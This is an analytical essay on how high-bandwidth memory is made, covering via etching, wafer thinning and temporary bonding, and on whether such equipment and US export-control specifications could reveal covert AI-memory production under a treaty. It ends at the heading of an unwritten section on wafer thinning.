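# Through-silicon via etch, wafer thinning and temporary bonding tools as evidence of AI-memory production

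## How stacked memory is made, and what a tool signature is

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several memory chips stacked on top of each other, with thin copper connections running vertically through the silicon. The chips are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Engineers call a bare chip a die, and they call the DRAM dies in an HBM stack core dies. A base die under them handles traffic between the stack and a processor. HBM is used mainly in AI accelerators, the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Several stacks sit close beside the processor on an interposer, a slab (often of silicon) whose fine wiring connects them to it.

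Accelerators need HBM because they can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can feed them. A large model's numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more, are stored in memory, and the processor has to fetch them repeatedly. In *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, an article from the equipment maker Applied Materials, An and Zhao (2026) describe today's AI processors as increasingly limited by how fast they can get data from memory. Stacking makes room for far more wires. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines and moves up to 2 terabytes per second, double the rate of HBM3, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). Each core die connects to only some of those lines, so the stack works as a set of independent channels that all run at once. HBM also uses a large share of an accelerator's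 power, up to 248 watts on average across three Nvidia H200s, or about 35% of each device's 700-watt budget, according to *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count only three producers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), though Chinese firms are trying to join them. A government that meant to cheat on a promise to limit its AI hardware would therefore need a hidden supply of HBM as well as hidden processors. Making HBM in its present form takes separate machines to etch deep holes in silicon, grind wafers very thin, and hold thin wafers on temporary carriers. Factories also use these machines to make image sensors, motion sensors, power devices and ordinary memory, so an inspector who finds them, or a record of their sale, may not have learned much.

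### One DRAM wafer, step by step

Stacked memory is made on 300 mm silicon wafers, each about 0.775 mm thick and carrying hundreds of dies. Applied Materials' *HBM* counts about 19 "materials engineering steps" added to the roughly 700 process steps of conventional DRAM, an increase of under 3%. Ten are on the front of the wafer, to make the vertical connections and the contacts above them, and nine are on the back. The source is an undated marketing article from around 2024, and the company says its equipment serves about 75% of the added steps. Because the count covers only one kind of step, it may leave out purely mechanical work such as grinding or gluing. The sequence below has roughly twenty operations, depending on how one divides them, so the scale looks right.

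Through-silicon vias (TSVs) are copper-filled holes that carry signals or power vertically through a die. HBM makers cut them partway through the DRAM process, after the transistors are made but before the upper layers of wiring are added. Course slides from CIHLab (2025) give this order, called via-middle, as the HBM flow. *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) distinguishes it from via-first, where the holes are made before the transistors, and via-last, where they are made after the transistors and later in the flow than in via-middle. Via-middle puts the deep etcher inside the memory factory, while thinning and carrier work come later and can happen in a different building.

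Deep reactive-ion etching (DRIE), a plasma process for making steep-walled holes and trenches, cuts the hole. A 2023 review, *Research of Vertical via Based on Silicon, Ceramic and Glass*, describes the usual method, named after the company Bosch. The machine alternates short bursts of sulphur hexafluoride, which etches silicon in every direction, with bursts of a second gas that leaves a protective film on the walls. Repeating the cycle deepens the hole without widening it much.

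The holes are blind, meaning that they stop partway into the wafer, because a hole through the whole wafer would be too narrow for its depth. Applied Materials gives 5 µm as the current standard diameter for HBM vias. A hole that wide through the full 775 µm of a wafer would have an aspect ratio (depth divided by width) of 155. An and Zhao present it as an achievement that a plating machine can fill vias under 3 µm wide at aspect ratios beyond 10. So the maker etches a hole a few tens of microns deep and later removes the silicon underneath it. The etcher, the grinder and the temporary carrier belong to one process because a short via is only useful in a thin die, and a thin wafer can't support itself.

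Next the hole needs three linings. Silicon conducts, so the first is an insulator, usually silicon dioxide. The machine has to deposit it at low temperature because the transistors are already in place. The second is a barrier of titanium, tantalum or one of their nitrides. A 2017 review, *Three-Dimensional Integrated Circuit (3D IC) Key Technology*, explains that the barrier keeps copper atoms from diffusing out of the via during later heating at around 400 °C and helps the copper stick. The third is a thin copper seed layer, which conducts the current for plating.

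Physical vapour deposition, the usual method for coating the inside of a via, covers the sides and floor poorly once the aspect ratio passes about 10. *The impact of sidewall copper grain condition on thermo-mechanical behaviors of TSVs*, a 2024 experiment on a 300 mm wafer, shows that the coating can be uneven even in large vias, 12 µm wide and 110 µm deep. The recipe specified a barrier of 300 nm of tantalum and 60 nm of tantalum nitride, but the barrier measured roughly 5 nm at its thinnest. Applied Materials warns that gaps in the seed layer will cause voids in the copper fill.

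Plating then fills the hole. The wafer sits in a copper solution while a current deposits copper on the seed layer, and chemical mechanical polishing removes the surplus. The factory finishes the front of the wafer by completing the wiring and adding microbumps, tiny metal contacts that will later join one die to the next.

The wafer has to be mounted face down on something rigid before its back can be processed. *Fabrication and Electrical Characterization of High Aspect Ratio Through-Silicon Vias* describes a laboratory version of the whole sequence, in which researchers glue the wafer to a glass holder with a polymer adhesive, then thin and polish the back until the copper shows. In production, temporary bonding machines glue the wafer to its holder. A saw usually trims the wafer's rounded rim beforehand, since grinding would otherwise leave a knife edge that chips. The grinder then removes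 nearly all of the silicon, commonly stopping a few microns short of the copper. A reveal etch removes the last silicon and leaves the via ends protruding. Manufacturers then deposit an insulating film, polish the back again and add the back-side contacts.

An and Zhao put today's HBM dies at roughly 1/25th the thickness of conventional DRAM. The height limit of the finished stack gives an independent check. The standards body JEDEC now allows 775 µm, so a stack of sixteen core dies on a base die has about 45 µm per layer, including the joints. Silicon that thin warps, and Applied Materials sells a machine whose only purpose in this process is to add a film that counteracts the warping. Rick Reed of Amkor Technology, a packaging company, told Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Thin Wafer Processing* that vias require very controlled thinning, and that temporary bonding and debonding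 become necessary immediately because back-side work nearly always follows.

Debonding machines release the finished wafer from its carrier, normally onto a sheet of tape on a frame, and a saw or laser cuts it into dies. Placement machines then stack the good core dies on a wafer of base dies, which also needs a carrier if it is thin. The CIHLab slides describe this chip-to-wafer stacking with microbumps on both faces of each die, and then a test of the stacks before the wafer is cut. In one variant, the maker melts all the solder joints at once and flows moulding compound between the dies.

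The industry has expected for years to replace microbumps with hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper, but the change has been delayed. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* attributes the delay to JEDEC raising the height limit from 720 µm, which left room for solder. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) expects hybrid bonding to reach memory at the end of the decade, with HBM4E and HBM5. A verifier who learns the microbump flow today could therefore use that knowledge for some years. Hybrid bonding would change the end of the sequence but keep the etching, thinning and carrier steps.

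### The same steps without the memory

A silicon interposer with vertical connections goes through almost the same steps as a wafer for stacked memory: etching deep holes, insulating them with oxide, adding barrier and seed layers, plating with copper, and wiring both faces. The process is simpler because the interposer has no transistors. *Temporary Bonding and De-bonding Process for 2.5D/3D Applications* (2020) calls temporary bonding a key technology for both interposers ("2.5D") and stacked dies ("3D").

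A maker can avoid carriers, though, by keeping the interposer thick. *Inkjet printing technology for increasing the I/O density of 3D TSV interposers* describes wafers 305 µm thick, etched from both sides, and gives avoiding temporary bonding and debonding as a reason for that thickness. An interposer plant might therefore own all three types of machine or only some of them. Interposers also go into AI accelerators, so the plant is relevant to an AI treaty even though it makes no memory, which makes it hard to classify alongside an HBM line.

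Research centres can also have every family of tool. GINTI's *200mm/300mm Silicon-Based TSV Fab Process Modules* lists the machines on Tohoku University's line: a deep silicon etcher, two kinds of liner deposition, a sputtering machine for high aspect ratios, an electroplater, an edge-trimming saw, a grinder-polisher, a temporary bonder and a debonder. They handle wafers of the size that memory factories use. Applied Materials and a public research institute run a larger line in Singapore, with nearly 100 tools in an integrated via and microbump line. Neither line exists to produce HBM in volume, but an inspector with only a list of machine types would flag both.

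### What treaty proposals say about equipment

No international agreement currently limits AI hardware, but researchers have drafted several. Most would work by controlling chips, so they need a way to detect chips made in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of controlling chips into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing hidden chips. Monitoring memory production is part of the second task.

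*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that restricts chip-making machines as well as chips, because a factory adds more computing power every month for years, while a shipment of chips adds a fixed amount. A state could join, build up a supply chain under the agreement's protection and then withdraw. The draft therefore presumes approval for sales of AI chips among member states, but not for sales of chip-making equipment. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists control of critical equipment and materials, along with surveillance for new chip factories ("fabs") and inspections of existing ones.

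Monitoring fab suppliers' sales for signs of cheating is different from restricting those sales. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the clearest account of such monitoring, though as an illustration, not a recommendation. A state could make AI chips secretly by under-reporting output at a declared fab, hiding extra machines there, or running an undeclared fab. Baker suggests detecting an undeclared fab through satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring of suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a specific suspected site. He suggests detecting hidden machines at a declared fab by having inspectors look for them and check the building's layout, and by monitoring the fab's purchases.

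A declared fab may be a likelier place to hide HBM production than a secret one. Via-middle processing requires cutting the vias partway through the DRAM process, and a country that openly makes ordinary DRAM already runs 700 of the 719 steps in a known building. Converting part of such a plant would require some extra machines but no new factory that satellites could photograph.

Baker draws on nuclear inspections, where purchases have mattered before. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to seek approval through a United Nations channel for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. In Syria, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked about suspect material and was told it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its use as acid filtration. The documents exposed a cover story, though they didn't prove that a reactor existed. Baker stresses that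 the IAEA's remote evidence is typically only suggestive and that the agency needs something firmer before it accuses a state. Of the four states where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites, intelligence tips were the main or only trigger in three. He also notes that uranium enrichment scatters telltale particles that inspectors can pick up at some distance, while AI has no obvious equivalent.

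Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also suggest using customs data and financial intelligence. In trade records, they would look for a sudden surge of critical hardware into a region, far beyond what its declared facilities need. They note that local manufacture, older chips or shell companies could make this check fail. They think inspectors inside a fab could estimate its maximum output, for instance by counting lithography machines or measuring floor area.

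Their example is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips and is made only by the Dutch company ASML. Finding one at a site makes it relatively easy to know what sort of chip the site can produce, because the machine has one maker and a narrow set of uses. Deep etchers, grinders and bonders have a wider range of uses, so the argument for EUV does not transfer to them without further evidence.

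Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come close to raising this problem. They propose a registry of key production sites and the tracking of materials and parts, from raw materials to EUV machines, which they rate as medium feasibility and one to three years away. They add that it is unclear whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They are more confident that a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build, and they think international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose one.

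Koopmanschap and Barten also think a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to build, and they expect this to hold for some years. They base this on the concentration of the supply chain, not on any test of how well a state could hide a fab. Their judgment would change if the compute threshold, the amount of computing above which an agreement restricts an activity, fell. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model takes less computing to train, so a smaller and cruder hidden factory would be enough to matter. Tracking chip-making equipment alongside chips would then strengthen the controls on fabs. Even so, they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before fab controls do, since a secret fab would remain larger and easier to find. Of the eight proposals they compare, only two include export controls on fab equipment, and their tables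 have no separate category for tracking equipment after its sale.

### Signatures, false alarms and odds

A signature is something observable that is more likely if a site makes HBM than if it doesn't. A false alarm occurs when the signature appears at a site that doesn't make HBM. A missed case occurs when a site makes HBM but the signature doesn't appear or nobody notices it. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. For example, an inspectorate that flags every buyer of a wafer grinder will miss few memory lines but raise many false alarms.

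The likelihood ratio measures how strong a signature is. It is the probability of the observation if the site makes HBM, divided by the probability of the same observation if the site does not. A ratio of 1 means the observation provides no evidence either way.

Koopmanschap and Barten's work on hidden data centres provides figures for a worked example of the likelihood ratio. They measure a data centre by how many Nvidia H100 accelerators would match its computing power. One equivalent to 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres and needs heavy cooling equipment, while only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. If nearly every data centre of that size has a cooling tower, the likelihood ratio is about 1 ÷ 0.03, or 33. An ordinary packaged air-conditioning unit can cool a data centre equivalent to 100 H100s, but about 43%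 of commercial buildings have such units, so the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3. A satellite-image classifier that they cite also did worse on small data centres, detecting every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missing all four below.

How much a given ratio should move an inspector depends on the base rate: the share of all sites owning such tools that make undeclared HBM, before any particular evidence comes in. The rule that combines them is Bayes' theorem written in odds. Let H stand for "this site makes undeclared HBM" and E for the evidence. Then

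P(H given E) ÷ P(not H given E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not H)] × [P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not H)]

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 400 sites own all three families of machine and two of them make undeclared HBM. The base rate is 0.5%, and the prior odds are 1 to 199. If an observation occurs at 90% of the sites making undeclared HBM and at 10% of the rest, its likelihood ratio is 9. The posterior odds are then 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4%. On average, the observation would flag 1.8 of the sites making undeclared HBM and about 40 of the others, so more than 95% of the flagged sites would be false positives. Even odds would require a likelihood ratio of 199.

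The 400 sites were defined by ownership of the machines, so counting ownership again as evidence would be a mistake. But the absence of the machines can be very informative. If HBM in its present form needs thinning and carrier equipment, a site with neither has a likelihood ratio near zero for doing the back-side steps, and an inspector can nearly rule it out. The inspector can't rule out the state on the same grounds, because it could etch vias at one site and thin the wafers at another.

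Several weak signatures can together be strong evidence, because their ratios multiply if they are independent. Two observations with a ratio of 9 each would raise the probability in the example from 0.5% to about 29%, and three would raise it to about 79%. But signatures may not be independent. If one customs record shows a deep etcher going to a plant and another shows a copper plating machine, the second record is real additional evidence against the plant making motion sensors, since many sensor makers etch deep trenches and never fill them with copper. It is almost no additional evidence against the plant making interposers, because an interposer line needs both machines for the same reason a memory line does.

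## What the specification of a deep silicon etcher shows

The deep etcher is the first specialised machine used in turning a wafer into stacked memory, and the US government has tried to define it in numbers. Contracts, data sheets and licence applications usually give such numbers: the diameter of wafer the machine takes, how narrow and deep a hole it can cut, how fast it cuts, and how much the depth varies across the wafer. If these numbers differed between a machine for HBM and a machine for motion sensors, an inspector could learn a good deal from paperwork alone. Whether they differ depends on the physical limits of etchers and on how alike the holes in different products are.

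### How the alternating etch works

The Bosch process starts with sulphur hexafluoride. A plasma breaks the gas apart and releases fluorine, which reacts with silicon to form silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that pumps carry away. According to Chip Scale Review (2023), a trade magazine, this reaction needs very little energy from the ions that strike the surface. Silicon dioxide resists fluorine much better than silicon does, so a patterned layer of it can mask the wafer, with openings where the holes should go.

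Fluorine attacks silicon in all directions, so one long etch would leave a rounded pit wider than its opening. To prevent this, after a few seconds the machine shuts off the sulphur hexafluoride and lets in octafluorocyclobutane, from which the plasma deposits a thin, Teflon-like film over the walls and floor of the hole. The machine then switches back to sulphur hexafluoride. An electric field pulls ions straight down, and they strip the film from the floor but mostly miss the walls, so the fluorine reaches bare silicon only at the bottom. If each cycle removed half a micron, a 50 µm hole would take 100 cycles.

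Each burst still etches slightly sideways before the next coating, leaving a stack of shallow scoops, called scallops, on the wall. Semiconductor Digest, another trade magazine, reports that the process achieves aspect ratios above 20 and high etch rates but leaves these rough edges. Shorter bursts make smaller scallops. In an example from Chip Scale Review, engineers etched holes 10 µm wide and about 45 µm deep in 300 mm wafers and kept the scallops under 40 nm.

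Scallops matter more in a via than in most other deep structures, because a via's linings must cover its walls without gaps. The Japanese etcher maker Samco lists the requirements in *Non-bosch process scallop-less DRIE*. The mask must not overhang the hole, because an overhang would make the insulator coat the wall badly. The walls should be smooth and slightly tapered so that sputtered metal reaches them. Large scallops can make the copper peel away and leak current, and sharp corners at the bottom concentrate the electric field until the insulator breaks down. Samco sells a scallop-free etch for this purpose as well as a Bosch etch. Its *Process Solutions for TSV-Based 3D IC Integration* adds that the hole must not tilt. A one-degree tilt would put the bottom of a 50 µm via almost 0.9 µm out of place.

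Etching also slows as the hole deepens. Fluorine must travel down a narrow shaft, reacting and colliding on the way, and the silicon tetrafluoride must leave by the same route. Ions that arrive slightly off the vertical hit the walls instead of the floor. Chip Scale Review describes a similar effect for the protective film. Gas flow delivers the film-forming molecules near the surface, but deeper down they must diffuse, so more film builds up at the top than at the bottom. These effects depend on the hole's depth relative to its width, so engineers use this aspect ratio to express how hard a hole is to make.

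Measurements on real wafers also show that the depth a machine achieves depends partly on the pattern its owner gives it to etch. *Smart metrology control of Through Silicon Via etching process* (Alliata, Lynch and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of etched but unfilled vias on three kinds of 300 mm wafer, taken with an optical sensor made by the researchers' employer, UnitySC. On a wafer with vias nominally 3 µm wide and 30 µm deep, wider holes were also deeper, and the paper suggests that a wider opening lets in more of the etching gas. On a wafer with 4 µm by 60 µm vias, width did not explain the variation in depth. Holes at the centre were shallower than holes at the edge, which the paper attributes to an uneven plasma, and holes in dense clusters were deeper than isolated ones.

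### From motion sensors to copper vias

The German company Robert Bosch developed the process in the 1990s to make sensors. In the conference abstract *Deep Reactive Ion Etch*, Elpin Goh (2025) of Lam Research, an American equipment maker, writes that the technique began with MEMS, the tiny mechanical devices in motion sensors and microphones, and then spread to image sensors, radio-frequency devices, power semiconductors and via-based packaging. Goh says Lam's two families of deep etcher have been in volume production for more than two decades, and that the company is now improving them for uses including isolation trenches in image sensors, trenches in power devices, and vias. Lam thus develops and sells its deep etchers for all of these markets.

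The holes differ a good deal. Published measurements exist for several kinds of via. For the others, the figures here are rough values that engineers commonly quote, and individual products vary around them.

An accelerometer contains a comb of silicon fingers that move when the device does. The etcher cuts gaps of about 2 µm between the fingers, through a silicon layer perhaps 20 to 50 µm thick. A MEMS microphone needs a much cruder cut, a cavity hundreds of microns wide through most or all of the wafer. In an image sensor, trenches a few microns deep and far narrower than that stop light and charge from leaking between neighbouring pixels. Some high-voltage transistors, called superjunction devices, contain trenches a few microns wide and 40 to 50 µm deep, which the maker refills with silicon of the opposite electrical type.

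Interposer vias are commonly about 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep. For vias through working chips, *Process development and optimization for high-aspect ratio through-silicon via (TSV) etch* describes a 6 µm by 55 µm process, which its developers then scaled to 3 µm by 50 µm. They had to reduce a notch under the mask, preserve more of the photoresist, make the depth more uniform and raise the etch rate. The abstract doesn't link the vias to HBM or any other product. *300-mm Production-Worthy Magnetically Enhanced Non-Bosch Through-Si-Via Etch* (Teh, Caramto and colleagues, 2010) reports vias 1 to 5 µm wide with aspect ratios up to 20, on 300 mm wafers, for stacked logic chips.

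None of the published measurements here comes from a named HBM product, but the height limit on a sixteen-die stack leaves about 45 µm per layer. Standard 5 µm vias would therefore have an aspect ratio of about 9, or slightly more if the maker etches deeper than the finished die and polishes off the excess.

| Structure | Width (µm) | Depth (µm) | Aspect ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Via, 16-die HBM stack | 5 | about 45 | about 9 | Calculated from stack height |
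| Via, product unnamed | 6, later 3 | 55, later 50 | 9, later 17 | *Process development and optimization* |
| Vias on three wafer types | 3 to 4 | 30 to 60 | 10 to 17 | Alliata and colleagues |
| Via for stacked logic | 1 to 5 | varies | up to 20 | Teh and colleagues |
| Via, test wafer | 10 | about 45 | 4.5 | Chip Scale Review |
| Interposer via | about 10 | about 100 | about 10 | Commonly quoted |
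| Accelerometer gap | about 2 | 20 to 50 | 10 to 25 | Commonly quoted |
| Microphone cavity | hundreds | 300 or more | about 1 or less | Commonly quoted |
| Image-sensor trench | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2 to 6 | 20 or more | Commonly quoted |
| Superjunction trench | 2 to 5 | 40 to 50 | 10 to 20 | Commonly quoted |

Aspect ratio is a poor way to tell these products apart. HBM vias fall in the middle of the range, and accelerometers, image sensors and power devices reach higher ratios. The comparison slightly understates how hard vias are to etch, because gas reaches the bottom of a long trench more easily than the bottom of a round hole of the same width, so a 15:1 trench is easier to etch than a 15:1 via. Depth and width together work better, easily distinguishing an HBM via from a microphone cavity or a pixel trench, though not from a superjunction trench or a via in stacked logic.

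Wafer diameter is easier to check. Memory factories use 300 mm wafers, while many sensor and power-device lines still run on 150 mm or 200 mm. An inspector could set aside most etchers that cannot hold a 300 mm wafer, because they are of little use to an HBM line. A 300 mm etcher is weaker evidence of HBM production each year, because speciality production is shifting to volume manufacturing on 300 mm wafers, according to Goh.

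### The American attempt to draw a line

In December 2024 the United States tried to identify the etchers that matter for HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, added two kinds of etcher to entry 3B001 of the export control list, which covers chip-making equipment (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). Sellers need a licence to send these etchers to Macau or to a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

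Item 3B001.c.4 covers equipment designed for etching through-silicon vias that meets three conditions together:

- a silicon etch rate above 7 µm per minute;
- a variation in etch depth within one wafer of 2% or less;
- a via aspect ratio of 10:1 or more.

Item 3B001.c.3 covers machines for the reveal etch on the back of a thinned wafer. Such a machine must have at least two independent radio-frequency power sources and two independent gas sources. It must also be able to compensate for uneven grinding and detect when the via ends appear.

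In the rule's preamble, the Bureau says it believes that 10:1 describes the vias in advanced packaging and not those in legacy processes. It treats the via etcher's speed and evenness figures as requirements for high volume and good yield. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the item similarly, as a country-wide control on the via etchers most useful for HBM, meant to leave sales for older chips open.

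The published via dimensions support half of the Bureau's belief. Few older vias seem to reach 10:1. The 10 µm by 45 µm holes have a ratio of 4.5, and the wide vias in early image-sensor packages had ratios of only one or two. Vias in stacked logic go far above 10:1, but that is advanced packaging, so Teh and colleagues' results don't contradict the Bureau.

It is less certain that advanced vias reach 10:1, because some fall just short. The 6 µm by 55 µm process has a ratio of about 9, and so does a 5 µm via in a sixteen-die HBM stack. The ratio has also changed with each generation of memory. Under the older 720 µm height limit, an eight-die stack left up to 80 µm per layer and a twelve-die stack about 55 µm, which gives ratios of up to 16 and 11 for a 5 µm via. Because the height limit is nearly fixed, adding dies makes each die thinner and each via shorter, so the ratio drops unless the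 maker also narrows the via. Makers appear to be doing so. Alliata and colleagues describe the latest and next generations of HBM as having vias under 5 µm wide with ratios above 10, and a 4 µm via through 45 µm of silicon would have a ratio of 11.

This weakness probably matters less when judging a machine than when judging a hole. The item describes what an etcher can do, and a memory maker that needs 9:1 holes now will likely buy a machine that can also make the narrower ones it may need later. However, a firm that wanted to stay below the threshold could order an etcher rated at 9:1 and still use it for some HBM designs.

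The larger difficulty for a treaty inspector, who needs to separate HBM from everything else, is that the Bureau chose the 10:1 threshold to separate advanced packaging from legacy packaging. Vias for stacked logic also meet the threshold, and common interposer vias are right at 10:1.

### Numbers that depend on how one measures them

The item sets a 2% limit on depth variation but does not define how to measure it. Engineers commonly express this variation in at least three ways: the difference between the deepest and shallowest holes divided by the average depth, half that figure, or the standard deviation divided by the average depth.

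Whether a wafer meets the 2% condition can depend on how the variation is calculated, as measurements by Alliata and colleagues show. On the 30 µm vias, depth varied by 1.14 µm across 540 measured points. The full spread is 3.8% of the nominal depth, which fails, and half of it is 1.9%, which passes. On the 60 µm vias, depth varied by 2.8 µm among isolated holes and 3.3 µm among clustered ones, over only nine dies. Half the spread is 2.3% and 2.8% respectively, so that wafer fails by either calculation, though it might pass on the standard deviation. Alliata and colleagues call the variation on the 60 µm wafer high, but one wafer is not enough to tell whether the machine was poor or its owner had not finished tuning it.

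The speed condition has a similar gap. An etcher slows as the hole deepens, and the item doesn't specify whether a machine must average 7 µm per minute all the way down a 10:1 via or only reach that rate at some point. At exactly 7 µm per minute, a 50 µm via would take about seven minutes. A seller would report a higher rate for the same machine by measuring it in a wide, shallow opening than by averaging over a deep via.

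Neighbouring items on the same list partly avoid this problem because they specify hardware. Item 3B001.c.1.c, for another class of precise etcher, requires gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately controlled heating zones. An inspector could confirm those by looking inside the machine and reading the parts list. To confirm depth variation and etch rate, the inspector would have to etch test wafers with an agreed pattern and apply an agreed formula, or trust the maker's figures. A treaty that borrowed the American numbers would need to specify the pattern and the formula.

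Item 3B001.c.4 applies to equipment "designed for" via etching, but the makers' markets overlap. On a plain reading, a deep etcher designed for superjunction trenches could match a via machine in speed and evenness and still fall outside the item. It might instead fall under 3B991, an entry for ordinary dry etchers that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. That entry covers any single-wafer etcher with cassette loading and load locks, the sealed chambers through which wafers enter a vacuum. Most production etchers have these features, so the entry doesn't distinguish via machines from the rest.

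A note to the etch section extends the item to etching by sequential or non-sequential reactions, so it covers machines that etch continuously as well as those that use the Bosch process. That is sensible, given that Teh and colleagues used a non-Bosch machine and Samco sells a scallop-free etch. An inspector who searched only for alternating-gas machines would miss both.

### The reveal etcher as a narrower sign

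The reveal etcher of item 3B001.c.3 has fewer other uses than the via etcher. Motion sensors, pixel trenches and power-device trenches have no buried copper for a factory to expose from the back, so their makers have no reason to buy a detector that recognises the ends of vias. The remaining uses are products with buried vias, namely HBM, other stacked DRAM, stacked logic and thin interposers. A reveal etcher is therefore strong evidence that a site makes, or intends to make, products with vias, but weak evidence about which ones.

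Other elements of the item are more common than the combination. The British maker SPTS lists via etching, via reveal and wafer thinning together in *Etch and Deposition Solutions for 2.5D/3D Packaging* and offers them for both interposers and stacked dies. SPTS (2021) also published a case study with the Belgian research centre imec, in which a plasma etcher thinned wafers to 5 µm before via etching. The machine corrected the unevenness left by grinding, used endpoint detection to stop at the right depth, and removed silicon at more than 9 µm per minute. It therefore showed two of the four features in the reveal item, although there were no vias to reveal. The difference is the endpoint detector, which the item requires to be made for via reveal. An inspector would have to ask the maker whether a detector that stops at a set thickness could also do that job after a change of software or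 optics.

### Why the Bureau still looks at each buyer

The December 2024 rule sorts chip-making equipment into two tiers. According to the preamble, entry 3B001 now covers machines designed specifically for advanced chips or used only by advanced chipmakers. A new entry, 3B993, covers machines that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses elsewhere. The Bureau decided that these machines did not warrant country-wide licence requirements or a presumption of denial. For that reason it moved seven kinds of equipment from 3B001 to the less strict 3B993, including one class of high-aspect-ratio etcher.

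The via etcher does not fit neatly into either tier. The Bureau explained that it put the etcher on the strict list because every sale to the named countries requires a licence. But it also promised to judge applications case by case, unless the buyer falls under section 744.23, which restricts sales for advanced chipmaking and supercomputers, or under the other end-use and end-user rules in the same part of the regulations. The preamble contains no such promise for the reveal etcher.

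This arrangement makes sense if the Bureau wants to see every sale but doesn't think the specification is enough to decide any of them. The aspect ratio triggers an application, and officials then look at who is buying and what the buyer's factory makes. A treaty inspectorate could do the same, using specifications to choose which purchases to ask about, but it would have to examine the buyer, the site and the product to assess those purchases.

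The Bureau updated the regulations again in January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but in August 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still had the same wording for both etchers. It still didn't define depth variation, though the lithography items beside them had grown. More changes may follow, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reports that the Bureau planned to carry out the export parts of the administration's AI Action Plan by the end of the 2026 fiscal year on 30 September. Those parts include closing loopholes in controls on chip-making sub-systems.

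A control of this kind has failed before. In July 2014 the equipment industry's trade association told the Bureau that a Chinese company was making plasma etchers as good as those the United States then restricted. Officials visited the producer in China and a factory that used one of its machines. A notice in the Federal Register (2015) concluded that China could get enough comparable etchers at home to make the control ineffective, and the Bureau proposed removing it from the international list as well. The case shows how a performance threshold loses its value once a maker outside the control system can meet it. It doesn't show that China could make good via etchers, because the notice concerned etchers in general and named flash memory and radio chips among their uses.

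The problem is milder with makers inside the system. Lam is American, SPTS is British and Samco is Japanese. The American rule also covers many machines that foreign firms make with American technology, but it exempts sellers in 33 listed countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom. A treaty body that wanted a complete register of via etchers would have to collect data from each of these governments, and they would all have to use the same thresholds for the register to be useful.

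### One machine, several products

The specification of a deep silicon etcher can show whether the machine is able to cut an HBM via. It is more useful when it shows that the machine cannot. A 200 mm etcher, or one limited to an aspect ratio of 3:1, would not be suitable for a modern HBM line.

Learning that a site's etcher meets the 10:1 item raises the odds of HBM production only a little. If one in three deep-etcher owners that don't make HBM had such a machine, the likelihood ratio couldn't exceed 3, even if every HBM maker had one. In the earlier example, where two of 400 sites made undeclared HBM, a ratio of 3 would raise the probability for one site from 0.5% to about 1.5%. The one-in-three share is invented, and the real share depends on the legitimate demand for via etchers.

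Owners can also change what an etcher does after they buy it. The recipe that sets gas flows, burst lengths, power and pressure is software, and the pattern comes from the mask. Researchers have run a continuous etch, with oxygen, argon and sulphur hexafluoride flowing together, on an SPTS deep etcher. The three wafer types that Alliata and colleagues measured differed in mask design and target depth, from 30 to 60 µm. Switching a 300 mm machine from superjunction trenches to vias would take test wafers and some weeks or months of tuning, in part to get the smooth, tapered walls that copper needs. Changing wafer size, or adding a power source or a better wafer holder, means new hardware and probably a visit from the maker's engineers. The owner of a declared sensor line with capable 300 mm etchers could therefore switch to vias without a new etcher purchase that others could notice, but would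 still need the copper, thinning and carrier equipment.

An inspector has to look at what comes out of the machine to learn how it is used. The stored recipes would help if the owner has not deleted them. Etched wafers would help more, and they can be measured without being destroyed. Alliata and colleagues tested a sensor that measured the depth of holes 3 µm wide and about 52 µm deep from the front of the wafer, with repeat readings agreeing to within a few hundredths of a micron. It also measured the widths at the top and bottom, about 3.04 µm and 2.92 µm, a taper of well under a tenth of a degree. Such a slight taper would suit a hole meant to be filled with metal.

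An inspector could not tell stacked logic from stacked memory by measuring the vias, however precisely, and would need to see the circuits around them. An interposer has no transistors, a logic die has irregular blocks of them, and a DRAM die has large, regular arrays of memory cells. DRAM with vias is not always HBM, because some server memory modules also use stacked dies. Those modules need far fewer vias per die, so the inspector could tell them apart from HBM by counting the vias under a microscope.

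## What wafer thinning shows through thickness, flatness and finish

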